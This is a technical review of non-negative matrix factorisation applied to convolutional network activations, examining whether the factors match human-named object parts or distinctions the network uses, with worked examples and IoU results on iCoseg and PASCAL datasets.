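# Non-negative matrix factorisation of convolutional network activations: human-meaningful parts or the network's own distinctions

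## How activations are factorised, and what the question asks

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much smaller non-negative tables. Researchers apply it to the numbers that an image-recognition network computes partway through, because it reduces them to a few components that a person can view as heat maps over the photographs. Many of those heat maps fall on heads, legs or wheels. But when Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, ran NMF on photographs of motorbikes with three components, one component covered the top of the wheel and another the bottom, although the annotators had outlined each wheel whole.

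Collins and colleagues describe the heat maps from their method, Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), as revealing "what the network 'perceives' as similar". If that is right, the two half-wheels reveal a distinction the network makes. But NMF may have split the wheel only because using two of its three components there lowered its error. To choose between these explanations, we need to know exactly what the method computes.

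### From a photograph to two small matrices

Each layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) applies one set of small filters at every position of its input. For one image, a layer's output is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth. Height and width mark positions on a grid laid over the image, and depth counts the layer's channels, one per filter. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one filter responded at one position. The activations across all channels at a single position form a list that describes the patch of image around that position. Many CNNs apply the function max(x, 0), known as ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. The block then has no negative numbers, so NMF can be applied without changing any values.

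The grid is much coarser than the photograph. According to Collins and Süsstrunk's *Deep Feature Factorization for Content-Based Image Retrieval and Localization*, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 512 channels and one grid position for every 16 pixels in each direction. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels therefore becomes a 14 × 14 × 512 block of 100,352 activations.

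NMF needs a matrix, and a block has one dimension too many. DFF flattens it: every grid position becomes a row, and the activations at that position fill the columns. The rows from all the images then go into a single stack. With n images, a grid of h × w positions and c channels, the result is a matrix A with n·h·w rows and c columns. NMF looks for two non-negative matrices, H with n·h·w rows and k columns and W with k rows and c columns, that make the squared error

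‖A − HW‖²

as small as possible. The user fixes k, the rank, in advance. For a single position i the approximation reads

Aᵢ ≈ Hᵢ₁W₁ + Hᵢ₂W₂ + … + HᵢₖWₖ.

Each row of W is a direction, a fixed mixture of channels that tend to be active together. Each column of H holds the strength of one direction at every position of every image. Splitting that column into n pieces, reshaping each piece into an h × w grid and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives one heat map per image. A factor is a direction together with its heat maps. Collins and Süsstrunk call W the "what" and H the "where". The method models the activations at each position as a sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength there, with nothing subtracted. For example, strengths of 2, 0 and 0.5 give twice the first direction plus half the third.

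For 100 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the VGG-16 layer above, and k = 3, the matrix A has 19,600 rows and 512 columns, or about ten million numbers. H has 19,600 rows and 3 columns, which give each factor 100 heat maps of 14 × 14 cells. W has 3 rows and 512 columns. Together, H and W hold about 60,000 numbers, a reduction of more than 160 to 1, so a good deal of what the layer computed must be lost.

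The rank determines how finely the factors divide the images. On a set of gymnastics photographs, Collins and colleagues found that a single factor covered most of the gymnast's body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and with four, the balance beam had its own factor.

After flattening, a row of A carries no record of where in the image it came from. As Collins and colleagues point out, shuffling the rows would give the same factorisation, with the coefficients shuffled to match. So when a heat map forms a compact blob, the compactness comes from the activations rather than from NMF. Activations at neighbouring positions resemble each other, partly because those positions cover overlapping patches of the image. Similarly, NMF could only split the motorbike wheel into top and bottom because the activations in the two parts differed.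 Once W is fixed, two positions with identical activations get identical coefficients, except in degenerate cases. The difference is therefore in the network, but the heat maps don't show how large it is or whether anything later in the network depends on it.

### Where the method came from

In 2017, *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, by Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann, applied NMF to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. Collins and colleagues later used the same layer for their gymnast example. They wrote in June 2018 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously proposed applying NMF to the activations of a pre-trained neural network, but the 2017 paper had already done so.

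Kolouri and colleagues worked on one image at a time, using elastic NMF, a variant that penalises the size of the entries in both matrices. They chose the number of components to account for 95% of the variation in the activations, which came to seven for a small set of road-scene classes and five for a set of car photographs. A blob detector then cut out a patch of the photograph around each bright area in the heat maps, and a separate clustering step grouped the patches from different photographs. The groups included car wheels, legs, hands and hats. NMF is used only to find candidate regions within a single image, and the clustering links a wheel in one photograph to a wheel in another.

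Next, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in the online journal Distill on 6 March 2018. They flattened the activations of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, into a matrix of positions by channels and applied NMF to it. They wanted an interface that would show a person what a layer had detected, and tens of thousands of separate activations are too many to look at. They reported that the groups from NMF "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups found without the non-negativity constraint, but represent the activations less efficiently. They described this as their experience and gave no measurement to support it.

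They too computed a new set of groups for every image, and wrote that reusing one image's groups on another would not be effective. But if a group exists for only one photograph, nobody can check whether it picks out the same thing in the next. DFF instead stacks the positions of many images into one matrix, so that all the images share the same k directions. One can then see whether a factor that falls on the head in one photograph also does so in the others. Collins and colleagues added this pooling and the scoring of heat maps against annotators' outlines.

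Other ways of arranging the activations give different kinds of factors. In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Saini and Papalexakis (2018) gave each image one column holding every activation in a layer, and factorised these columns jointly with the images' pixels. The same filter at two positions then counts as two neurons, so nothing in the matrix links a shape on the left of an image to the same shape on the right. This is acceptable for the centred handwritten digits they mostly used, but much less so for photographs of motorbikes. In *CRAFT* (2022), each row is a crop of an image, with the activations averaged over the crop, so a factor describes a whole crop and does not directly produce a heat map. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) kept DFF's arrangement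 of positions by channels. They learned the directions from images of one class, then held them fixed and solved only for the heat maps for each new image.

### Activations, gradients or attributions

A factorisation reproduces whatever matrix it is given, as closely as k factors allow. Olah and colleagues concluded that the choice of matrix should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know what the network detected should factorise the activations. To find what would change the network's behaviour, they should factorise gradients, the rates at which an output rises as each activation rises. To find what caused the present behaviour, they should factorise attributions, which are estimates of how much each activation contributed to a given output. Olah and colleagues estimated each attribution by multiplying the activation by its gradient.

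The activation, gradient and attribution matrices can each have their largest value in a different channel. Suppose that at some position one channel has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0 with respect to the score for "motorbike", a second has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 5, and a third has 2 and 3. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives attributions of 0, 0 and 6. Only the third channel contributes to the score. The first has the largest activation but a gradient of 0, and the second would contribute only if it were active.

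DFF factorises the activations of one chosen layer without using any later layer, so deleting the later layers would leave the factors unchanged. This is the main reason to doubt that a DFF factor shows a distinction the network relies on. Training adjusted the chosen layer so that later layers could classify images from its output, so they probably use its large, regular patterns. But training does not necessarily remove differences that do no harm. NMF also favours strong activations spread over many positions, because fitting them removes more squared error. It may therefore give a factor to a strong pattern that no later layer uses, and none to a faint pattern that determines which of two classes the network chooses.

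Researchers later factorised attributions for a network that plays a video game, but two difficulties count against doing so every time. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so they need some preparation before NMF can be applied. Attributions are also estimates. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution techniques unreliable, since an output can depend on interactions between activations that a list of separate contributions does not capture. They thought the problem was slight between adjacent layers, where the mapping is close to linear, and judged attribution between high-level features and the output to be much more consistent than attribution back to the input.

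### What a factor could be

We can ask whether a factor matches a part that people name, and whether it is a used distinction, meaning a difference in activations whose removal changes the network's later computation or output. A factor may be only one of these, both, or neither.

The obvious way to test whether a factor matches a named part is to use labelled images. Annotators outline a head or a wheel, and the researcher computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the outline and the heat map, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Another approach is to show people the heat maps and see whether they independently choose the same word. High overlap or ready agreement is good evidence that the factor is a part people recognise, but low overlap is harder to interpret. A wheel 64 pixels across covers only four grid cells by four in the VGG-16 layer,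 so its heat map cannot follow the rim closely. Annotators also have to stop subdividing objects at some point, and the motorbike labels contained no "top of wheel" for a factor to match.

Testing whether the network uses a factor requires changing that factor's contribution to the activations, running the rest of the network, and comparing the outputs. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) describes one version of this test, which perturbs the factors' coefficients and calculates each factor's total Sobol index, the share of the resulting variation in the output that the factor accounts for, including through its interactions with the others.

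Deleting the factor for the top of the wheel might well lower the score for "motorbike", but that would show only that the network uses its activations on wheels. To test whether it uses the split, an experimenter would have to keep the wheel and erase the difference between its halves, for instance by replacing both directions with their average, and then check whether anything later in the network changes.

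A network could easily use distinctions that people have no word for. Olah and colleagues found several detectors for floppy ears in GoogLeNet that appeared to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, ear lengths and surroundings. They expected some learned abstractions to look alien to people. If the halves of the wheel are distinctions of this kind, a low IoU counts against the labels rather than the factor.

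Ideally, people can name a factor at once and the network also uses it, but the first property does not guarantee the second. Zhang and colleagues call a set of factors interpretable if it means something to people, and faithful if the network makes similar predictions when its activations are rebuilt from the factors. They warn that improving one can worsen the other. Fidelity in this sense is a property of the whole set, though, so ten factors can preserve a prediction even if two of them contribute nothing to it.

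The remaining kind of factor is one that people do not recognise and the network does not use. Some of these are to be expected, because NMF returns k factors whatever the activations contain. A factor is suspect if it disappears when the algorithm starts from different random numbers or when k goes from three to four. It is also suspect if a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, produces much the same heat maps. A factor that passes these checks reflects a stable pattern in the trained network's activations, but the network may still not use it. An intervention that finds no effect does not prove that a factor is unused, because the experimenter tests only particular outputs for particular images. For example, a factor that picks out the top and bottom of a wheel may not affect how the network tells a motorbike from a bus, but may affect how it tells a motorbike from a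 bicycle.

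## What non-negativity does and does not guarantee

The argument for treating NMF factors as parts rests on the constraint that neither matrix, H or W, may contain a negative number. Without this constraint, a standard calculation called the singular value decomposition would minimise the squared error ‖A − HW‖² directly. Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026), in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explain that the constraint makes the problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm finds the best answer in reasonable time for every matrix. Programs therefore start from a guess and improve it step by step.

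### Computing the factors

In 2000, Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a pair of update rules that remain a common starting point. One fills H and W with random positive numbers and then alternates between

H ← H ∘ (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W ∘ (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the multiplication ∘ and the division work entry by entry. For one entry of H, the numerator measures how well a direction lines up with the real activations at a position. The denominator measures how well it lines up with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction has too little of that direction, the ratio exceeds 1 and the strength rises.

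Suppose a single position has activations (3, 1) and there is a single direction (1, 1), whose strength starts at 1. The numerator is 3 + 1 = 4 and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so the strength doubles to 2. The reconstruction is now (2, 2), the numerator and denominator are both 4, and the strength stays at 2. Each channel is off by 1, and some error is unavoidable because no multiple of (1, 1) equals (3, 1).

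The updates only multiply non-negative numbers by non-negative numbers, so no entry turns negative. Lee and Seung proved that neither update can raise the squared error, but they pointed out that the error is convex (bowl-shaped) in H alone or in W alone, not in both together. The updates can therefore settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a different starting guess would have led to a better one. An entry that reaches exactly zero also stays zero, whatever happens to the rest of the matrix.

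This may matter less often than feared. Lu and colleagues found that different algorithms reached distinct local minima in only four of more than 400 experiments on audio, text, image and synthetic data. However, they counted two results as equivalent if one was a rotation of the other. Rotated factors have the same error but can have very different heat maps, so the finding is less reassuring for interpretation. The variation in a CNN's factors between runs has to be measured on CNN activations.

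### Why adding without subtracting favours parts

The year before, Lee and Seung had compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA) on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most and allows negative numbers. When each method used 49 components, PCA produced images that resembled distorted whole faces, while NMF produced patches such as mouths and noses.

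PCA can use whole-face components because one component can subtract what another adds. If a component includes a moustache and the next face has none, another component can cancel the moustache. NMF can't subtract, so a component that includes a moustache adds one to every face that uses that component. It is therefore better to keep the moustache in a separate component and use it only for faces that have one. This puts zeros in both matrices, because each component covers few pixels and each face uses only some of the components.

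Non-negativity favours a decomposition into parts but does not guarantee one. Lee and Seung's photographs were frontal views aligned by hand, so a given pixel always showed roughly the same part of the face. They warned that the method might fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints or objects with many moving parts. In 2004, Patrik Hoyer ran NMF on the ORL collection of faces, where the alignment is looser, and got components that covered whole faces.

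DFF avoids the alignment problem because its columns are channels rather than pixels. A channel that responds to wheels does so wherever the wheel is. But zeros in W now mean only that a direction uses few channels. Whether its heat map covers a small part of an object depends on the zeros in H.

### One matrix, many factorisations

Suppose two positions have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let A be the 2 × 2 matrix with these rows. If I is the identity matrix, then A = A·I and A = I·A are both exact non-negative factorisations with k = 2.

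Setting H = A and W = I gives an exact factorisation in which each direction is a single channel and both factors are active at both positions, so their heat maps overlap. Setting H = I and W = A is also exact, but each direction now mixes the two channels and each factor is active at only one position, with no overlap between the heat maps. There are infinitely many exact factorisations between these two, because the directions (1, t) and (t, 1) give one for any t from 0 to ½. The objective doesn't favour any of them, so the result depends on the starting guess.

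The activations at each position form a vector in a space with one axis per channel. Since no activation is negative, all the vectors lie in the region bounded by the positive axes. The k directions are the edges of a cone, and the factorisation is exact if the cone contains every vector. Because W is non-negative, the cone also stays inside this region. If there is a gap between the vectors and the region's boundary, the cone can often widen or narrow and still contain every vector.

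Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, introduced this picture in 2003. They showed that when every entry of the data is strictly positive, many cones fit. Their construction has as many directions as the data have dimensions, though, and DFF uses a handful of directions for 512 channels. With fewer directions than dimensions, the fit can be tighter: Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, gave a 6 × 6 matrix without a single zero whose factorisation into three components is unique. (Unique here always means unique up to reordering the factors and rescaling them, which leaves the heat maps the same apart from their brightness.)

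### When NMF provably recovers the parts

Donoho and Stodden also proved that NMF finds the true parts of a set of images if the set meets three conditions. Each image must be a sum of parts, with each part in one of several positions. Each part in each position must have a pixel that nothing else lights up. The set must contain every combination of positions.

They tested this on Swimmer, a set of 256 drawings of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso does not meet their conditions because it is in every image and never moves. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, explain for a similar example that an unchanging region can be attached to all the positions of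 one part, or shared between parts in any proportion, without changing the reconstruction. A channel that responds to the whole of a motorbike could leave similar traces in the directions for its wheels, seat and handlebars.

Pan and Doshi-Velez found that the theorem also needs each part to have more than two positions. A figure with two arms, each either up or down, has four possible images. NMF with four components can return either the four arm positions or the four complete images. Both factorisations are exact, so NMF may not recover the parts even when the data are built entirely from them.

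Natural photographs do not meet these conditions because objects hide one another. Where a dog stands in front of a man, the pixels show the dog, not the sum of the two. Laurberg and colleagues built images from pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, which have a unique factorisation when the pictures are added together. They then introduced errors, either by adding random noise or by changing the pixels where the man and dog overlapped so that they no longer showed the sum. The original pictures could still be recovered when either kind of error was small, but as the errors grew, the overlap did more damage than the noise.

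CNN activations are not simple sums either. Suppose a wheel contributes +3 to a channel before ReLU and grass contributes −2. A patch with both gives max(3 − 2, 0) = 1, whereas the separate activations add up to 3 + 0 = 3. The complete sampling requirement also doesn't suit DFF, which treats each grid position as a data point. To meet it, each position would have to contain every part of the object at once, and the positions together would have to show every combination of poses.

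Another set of conditions fits DFF better. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces one of them, separability, to the analysis of images recorded at many wavelengths. There, it requires every material to have a pure pixel, which contains only that material. In DFF, it requires every factor to have a pure position, where it alone is active. Each factor's direction is then a rescaled copy of the activations at its pure position. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) uses this fact to find such a factorisation efficiently, even with some noise.

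Pure positions are plausible for sky or the flank of an elephant, but much less so for small parts. The filter and pooling sizes in VGG-16 make each position in the last convolutional layer depend on a patch 196 pixels wide, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel photograph. The road, the engine and perhaps the rider therefore also affect the activations at the position over a wheel hub.

The factorisation may not be unique even if every factor has a pure position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, that NMF guarantees a unique decomposition under assumptions like separability. The 2 × 2 matrix above is a counterexample, because I·A has a pure position for each factor but A·I fits just as well. Every non-negative matrix of rank two is separable, as *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix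 Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) points out. Laurberg and colleagues proved uniqueness by also requiring the directions to contain enough zeros in a suitable pattern.

Collins and colleagues argue that the true zeros ReLU produces make the problem less ill-posed. If an activation is zero and the factorisation is exact, every factor must have a zero either in its strength at that position or in its weight on that channel. This limits how much the cone can vary. But DFF's factorisations are approximate, so a zero in A doesn't force zeros in the factors, and it isn't clear that the zeros fall in the right places. Pan and Doshi-Velez consider it hard in general to tell which of the published conditions a real dataset meets.

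One necessary condition for uniqueness is easier to inspect. Pan and Doshi-Velez cite a result that the factorisation cannot be unique if the region where one factor is active lies entirely inside the region of another. Suppose a wheel factor is active only where a broader motorbike factor is active too. We can add a little of the motorbike direction to the wheel direction and lower the motorbike factor's strength on the wheels to compensate. This leaves the product HW, and therefore the squared error, unchanged, even if the original fit was only approximate. We would expect an object and its parts to produce nested heat maps like these, which leave the exact division between the two factors undetermined.

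### Factors as soft clusters

NMF is closely related to clustering. If each row of H has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every position belongs to one factor, and the best direction for that factor is the average of its positions' activations. Minimising the squared error is then exactly k-means clustering. If the single non-zero entry can take any positive value, NMF groups positions by the relative sizes of their channel activations rather than by their overall strength. Ordinary NMF also lets a position belong to several factors.

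Suppose the motorbike wheel's activations change gradually, from (3, 1) at the top through (2, 2) in the middle to (1, 3) at the bottom. K-means with two clusters has to split the wheel somewhere, although the activations have no boundary. NMF can use the two extremes as its directions and represent the middle as half of each, so that one heat map fades as the other brightens. But colouring each position by its strongest factor makes the gradual change look like a sharp boundary again. One should therefore check the raw strengths before taking a split as evidence of two distinct things.

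### Large differences and important differences

If we keep only the top and bottom of that wheel, the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 3). With k = 1, the best NMF fit is the direction (1, 1) with strength 2 at both positions, which reconstructs (2, 2) twice and leaves a squared error of 4. With k = 2, the top and bottom get a factor each and the error falls to zero. The squares of the four activations add up to 20, so the second factor accounts for a fifth of the total.

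Suppose the next layer adds the two channels. It outputs 3 + 1 = 4 for the top and 1 + 3 = 4 for the bottom, and would also output 4 for their average, (2, 2). The factors mark a real difference in the activations, but that difference does not affect this layer's output. If the next layer instead subtracts one channel from the other, it outputs 2 and −2, so the difference does affect its output, yet NMF gives the same factors as before.

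NMF can also lose a small difference in activations that has a large effect on the next layer. Suppose two positions have activations (10, 0.1) and (10, 0), and the next layer multiplies the second channel by 100, so that channel contributes 10 at one position and 0 at the other. A single factor with the direction (10, 0.05) fits both positions with a squared error of 0.005, out of a total squared activation of about 200. With this reconstruction, the second channel would contribute 5 at both positions. A second factor could restore the difference, but on a real set of images that factor would remove far more error by fitting a larger difference elsewhere.

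The scale of a channel's activations is also partly arbitrary. If we multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10, the network still gives the same output for every image, because ReLU preserves the scaling. But errors in that channel now count a hundred times as much in NMF's objective, so two networks with identical outputs can have different NMF factors.

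### Smooth heat maps

NMF ignores where the positions lie, so much of the smoothness of DFF's heat maps comes from the overlap between neighbouring patches. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, neighbouring 196-pixel patches overlap by 180 pixels, away from the edges of the image. Their activations would usually be similar even if the network had learned nothing about objects.

Enlarging a heat map for display usually blends each cell into its neighbours, so a smooth curve around a head may look like a carefully traced outline even though the factorisation supplied only a few numbers along it.

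### Activations with negative values

Many newer networks replace ReLU with functions that let some negative values through, so plain NMF cannot be applied to their activations. One could set those values to zero or add a constant to every activation, but Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. Adding a constant also removes the zeros that help determine the factors, and introduces a background present at every position, like the torso in the Swimmer images.

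Semi-NMF keeps the strengths non-negative but lets the directions have negative entries. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, used it to factorise the activations of MLP layers in language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. These layers process each word or piece of a word separately. The algorithm alternates between solving directly for the directions and updating the strengths by multiplication. It then sets all but the largest entries of each direction to zero.

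To test the features, the researchers had another language model describe the texts that most strongly activated each one, then write new sentences, some fitting the description and some neutral. More than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. When they amplified features to steer the models' text towards a concept, semi-NMF did better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features drawn from a large set. So signed directions can be meaningful and can affect what a network does, at least in language models.

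When only the strengths must be non-negative, a positive entry in one direction can cancel a negative entry in another. The same kind of cancellation made PCA's faces hard to read. The factors are also less determined, because the cone no longer has to stay between the positive axes. Donoho and Stodden had already shown that a larger cone can always replace the present one in this case, so there are infinitely many factorisations. Which one the method finds depends on the starting values and on added rules, such as the number of entries that Shafran and colleagues keep in each direction.

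## Factors scored against labelled object parts

CNN activations don't meet the conditions under which NMF provably finds parts, so researchers have to measure whether its factors match the parts that people recognise. They usually calculate the intersection over union (IoU) between each factor's heat map and annotators' outlines of the parts. Researchers had scored single channels this way before Collins and colleagues scored factors.

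### Matching single channels to labels

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared every channel of a layer with 1,197 labels, 234 of which name parts, from five existing image datasets that they merged. For each channel, they found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged its activation maps to image size, and kept the area above the threshold as a mask. They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the masks with each label over the whole image collection, and gave the channel the highest-scoring label. A channel counted as a detector if its IoU with that label exceeded 0.04.

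This threshold is lenient, since a mask and a label of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. To check the labels, the researchers showed people fifteen image patches for each channel and asked whether the label described most of them. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted the automatic label in 71% of votes on average, and a label written by another person in 91%. For channels labelled as parts, the figures were 75% and 88%.

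Zhou and colleagues dropped positional words such as "left" and "top" when they merged the datasets. A channel that responds only to the top of a wheel can therefore match "wheel" at best. They acknowledged that a channel scores poorly if it responds to something people would recognise but the labels leave out.

They also tested whether random mixtures of channels match labels as well as the original channels do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel mixed all the old ones. The number of distinct labels with a detector fell by 80%. A rotation loses no information, and after they retrained the later layers on the rotated activations, the network's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% originally. A layer's channels can therefore match labels much less well while the network performs its task almost as well.

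NMF's directions are also mixtures of channels. Arbitrary mixtures rarely match a label, so when an NMF direction matches one, the match is unlikely to be luck. The comparison with random rotations is imperfect, though, because they include negative weights, which NMF never uses.

A layer with 256 channels has 256 chances to match one of the 1,197 labels, and channels that match nothing don't count as detectors. Deep feature factorisation (DFF) produces only a handful of factors, and the results include all of them. If it produces three factors and all three match parts, that is better evidence than three good matches among several hundred channels. Collins and colleagues also found the factors without labels, using labels only for evaluation. But someone has to name each factor, and the score depends on how they choose the name.

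### How DFF names and scores a factor

For most of their tests, Collins and colleagues named the factors automatically. They enlarged a factor's heat maps to the size of the photographs and found the 75th percentile of the values across the whole set of images. They set pixels below that value to 0 and the others to 1, which gave a mask for each image. For each labelled part, they calculated coverage, the share of the part's pixels that lie inside the masks. If coverage exceeded 0.5, they attached the part to the factor. Finally, they merged the attached parts into one region and calculated its IoU with the masks, again over the whole set.

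A factor can receive several part labels in this way, and several factors can receive the same label. One factor for birds received the labels "beak", "eye", "head", "neck" and "torso". A factor whose mask covers less than half of a labelled part does not receive that part's label. Both motorbike factors in the top-and-bottom split received the label "wheel", so each mask must have covered more than half of the wheel area, and the two masks must overlap.

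Suppose a mask covers 25% of the pixels in a set of cow photographs, while the torso covers 12%, the head 5% and the legs 6%. The mask contains the whole torso, the whole head and 60% of the legs, and the rest of it falls on grass. The IoU with the torso alone is 12/25, or 48%. Adding the head raises it to 17/25, or 68%. Adding the legs as well brings the shared area to 20.6% of the pixels and the combined area to 27.4%, which raises the IoU to 75%.

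Because of the coverage threshold, attaching a part always raises the score of an imperfect match, as long as the parts don't overlap one another. If a part has area *a* and coverage *c*, attaching it adds *ca* to the shared area and (1 − *c*)*a* to the combined area. This raises the IoU whenever *c*/(1 − *c*) is greater than the present IoU. Since *c* must exceed 0.5, the ratio is always above 1, which is the highest possible IoU. The cow factor gets 75% for matching "torso, head and legs", which together make up most of the animal.

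For cows and horses in the PASCAL-Part dataset, the researchers instead named the three factors by eye, using heat maps from five of about 140 images. They labelled one factor the head, one the neck and torso, and one the legs, then scored those names on the full set. This is a stronger test because the names don't depend on the scores. There are also only six ways to pair three factors with three names, which leaves little room for a lucky choice.

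### Five small sets of photographs

The iCoseg dataset has 38 sets of photographs, each taken on a single occasion and showing the same objects. Its annotators had outlined only whole objects. Collins and colleagues chose five sets, with between 5 and 41 images each, and divided the outlines into parts themselves, so they also decided how finely to divide each object. They factorised the activations of the last convolutional layer of VGG-19. For the elephant photographs, they obtained these scores:

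| Rank k | Labels attached to each factor, with IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | whole elephant 65 |
| 2 | torso, back and head 59; torso and legs 35 |
| 3 | back and head 46; torso 25; legs 21 |
| 4 | torso, back and head 58; head 36; torso 20; legs 16 |

From k = 2 upwards, factors with several labels average 49.5% and those with one label average 23.6%. The labelling rule explains some of this difference, but the size of the parts probably explains more.

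If a mask fills 25% of the pixels and a part fills 5%, their IoU can't exceed 5/25, or 20%, even if the heat map is brightest at the centre of the part. To reach 50% with this mask, a part has to fill at least 12.5% of the pixels. A score of 16% for an elephant's legs could therefore be close to the maximum or far below it, depending on how much of the photographs the legs fill. Collins and colleagues describe a factor that consistently fell on the wheels of aeroplanes but had a low IoU because its heat map was so coarse.

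The mask may not cover 25% of the pixels if many heat-map values are exactly zero. If a factor has zero strength at more than three quarters of the pixels, its 75th percentile is zero. No value is below zero, so the rule as written would put every pixel in the mask, and the limit for the 5% part would fall from 20% to 5%. If the program also discarded zeros, the mask would shrink to the pixels where the factor is active, and the part could score much more than 20%. In practice, multiplicative updates often leave tiny positive numbers in place of zeros. The mask then still covers a quarter of the pixels, but the factor has almost no strength at many of them.

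Network Dissection's fixed threshold creates the opposite problem. If a channel's mask fills 0.5% of a group of images and a label fills 5%, the IoU can't exceed 10%, however well the channel picks out the object. Scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared, and a score from either means little without the size of the part.

With k = 1, DFF returns one region for the whole object, which other methods can also produce. Collins and colleagues refined the masks with a conditional random field, which moves the edges of a mask towards edges in the photograph. The refined masks scored higher than the best of three earlier methods for the elephants (76% against 75%) and a set showing pyramids (70% against 57%). They scored lower than the best earlier method for the Taj Mahal (51% against 91%), a gymnast (52% against 94%) and the Statue of Liberty (62% against 94%). Collins's 2019 thesis,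 *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, describes his results on such tasks as comparable to or better than those of specialised methods, which is true of two of these five sets.

### Larger sets

The second test used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 classes of 69 to 2,008 images each. The photographs are harder, since many show several objects from various angles. With k = 1, Collins and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected area of each mask and counted it as correct if its IoU with an annotator's box exceeded 0.5. DFF was correct for 42.87% of the images, averaged over the classes, or 43.51% with refinement. The best earlier method scored 41.97%.

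The average hides large differences between classes. Without refinement, DFF found 79% of the cats and 67% of the dogs, but only 10% of the bottles and 4% of the chairs. Its lead over the earlier method is small, at 0.9 points, or 1.5 with refinement. The test requires only a box around the whole object, so it provides no evidence about parts.

The cows and horses provide the best evidence about parts. Collins and colleagues compared DFF with a compositional model that earlier researchers had trained on annotated parts, with built-in rules about their size, symmetry and nesting. They also included a simpler supervised method, which combines an outline of the whole animal with one of ten part shapes learned in advance. All figures are IoU in per cent.

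| Method | Cow: head | Cow: neck and torso | Cow: legs | Horse: head | Horse: neck and torso | Horse: legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional model | 41.55 | 60.98 | 30.98 | 47.21 | 66.74 | 38.18 |
| Outline and part shapes | 33.19 | 56.69 | 11.31 | 41.84 | 63.31 | 21.38 |
| DFF | 40.53 | 59.48 | 21.57 | 28.85 | 54.77 | 28.94 |
| DFF with refinement | 45.20 | 58.87 | 24.60 | 31.05 | 53.18 | 28.81 |

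DFF had seen no part labels, yet it scored within about a point of the compositional model on the cow's head and exceeded it after refinement. It did much worse on horses, where it trailed the compositional model by 18 points on the head and the simpler supervised method by 13. On legs, DFF beat the simpler method for both animals. Heads, torsos and legs evidently have different activations in VGG-19, or three factors could not have separated them this well over about 140 images. But the test covered only two classes, and the results differed considerably between them.

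The published scores for parts lack a comparison with masks made without any network. A central blob filling a quarter of each photograph might well cover more than half of most torsos, since photographers tend to centre their subjects, but it would do much worse at separating heads from legs. This is another reason to give the scores for heads and legs more weight than those for torsos or whole animals.

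### Layers and networks

Collins and colleagues used a different measure to compare layers. They took the IoU of each factor with its single best-matching part, excluding the background, and averaged over the factors. This avoids giving a factor a higher score for covering several parts, although each factor is still scored against the label that fits it best.

On the iCoseg sets, the factors matched parts clearly better in later blocks of VGG-19 than in earlier ones, but within a block, later layers did not always score higher. The average score was highest with three to five factors, and scores varied somewhat between runs with different random starts. Collins and colleagues note that the best number of factors depends partly on the annotators, because with more factors the heat maps become finer than the labels, for example by dividing a leg into ankle and thigh.

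VGG-16 and VGG-19 gave similar results, with or without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. ResNet-101, a deeper network, scored distinctly lower. This is surprising because Zhou and colleagues, in Network Dissection, found detectors for more distinct labels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet than in that of VGG, DenseNet, GoogLeNet or AlexNet. However, the ResNet layer also has more channels, and VGG had the most distinct labels per channel. The last layer of a ResNet usually has one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, so each grid cell covers four times the area of one in VGG. ResNet-101 may therefore have scored lower because its activations separate parts less well, or only because its heat maps are coarser.

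### DFF as a baseline for newer methods

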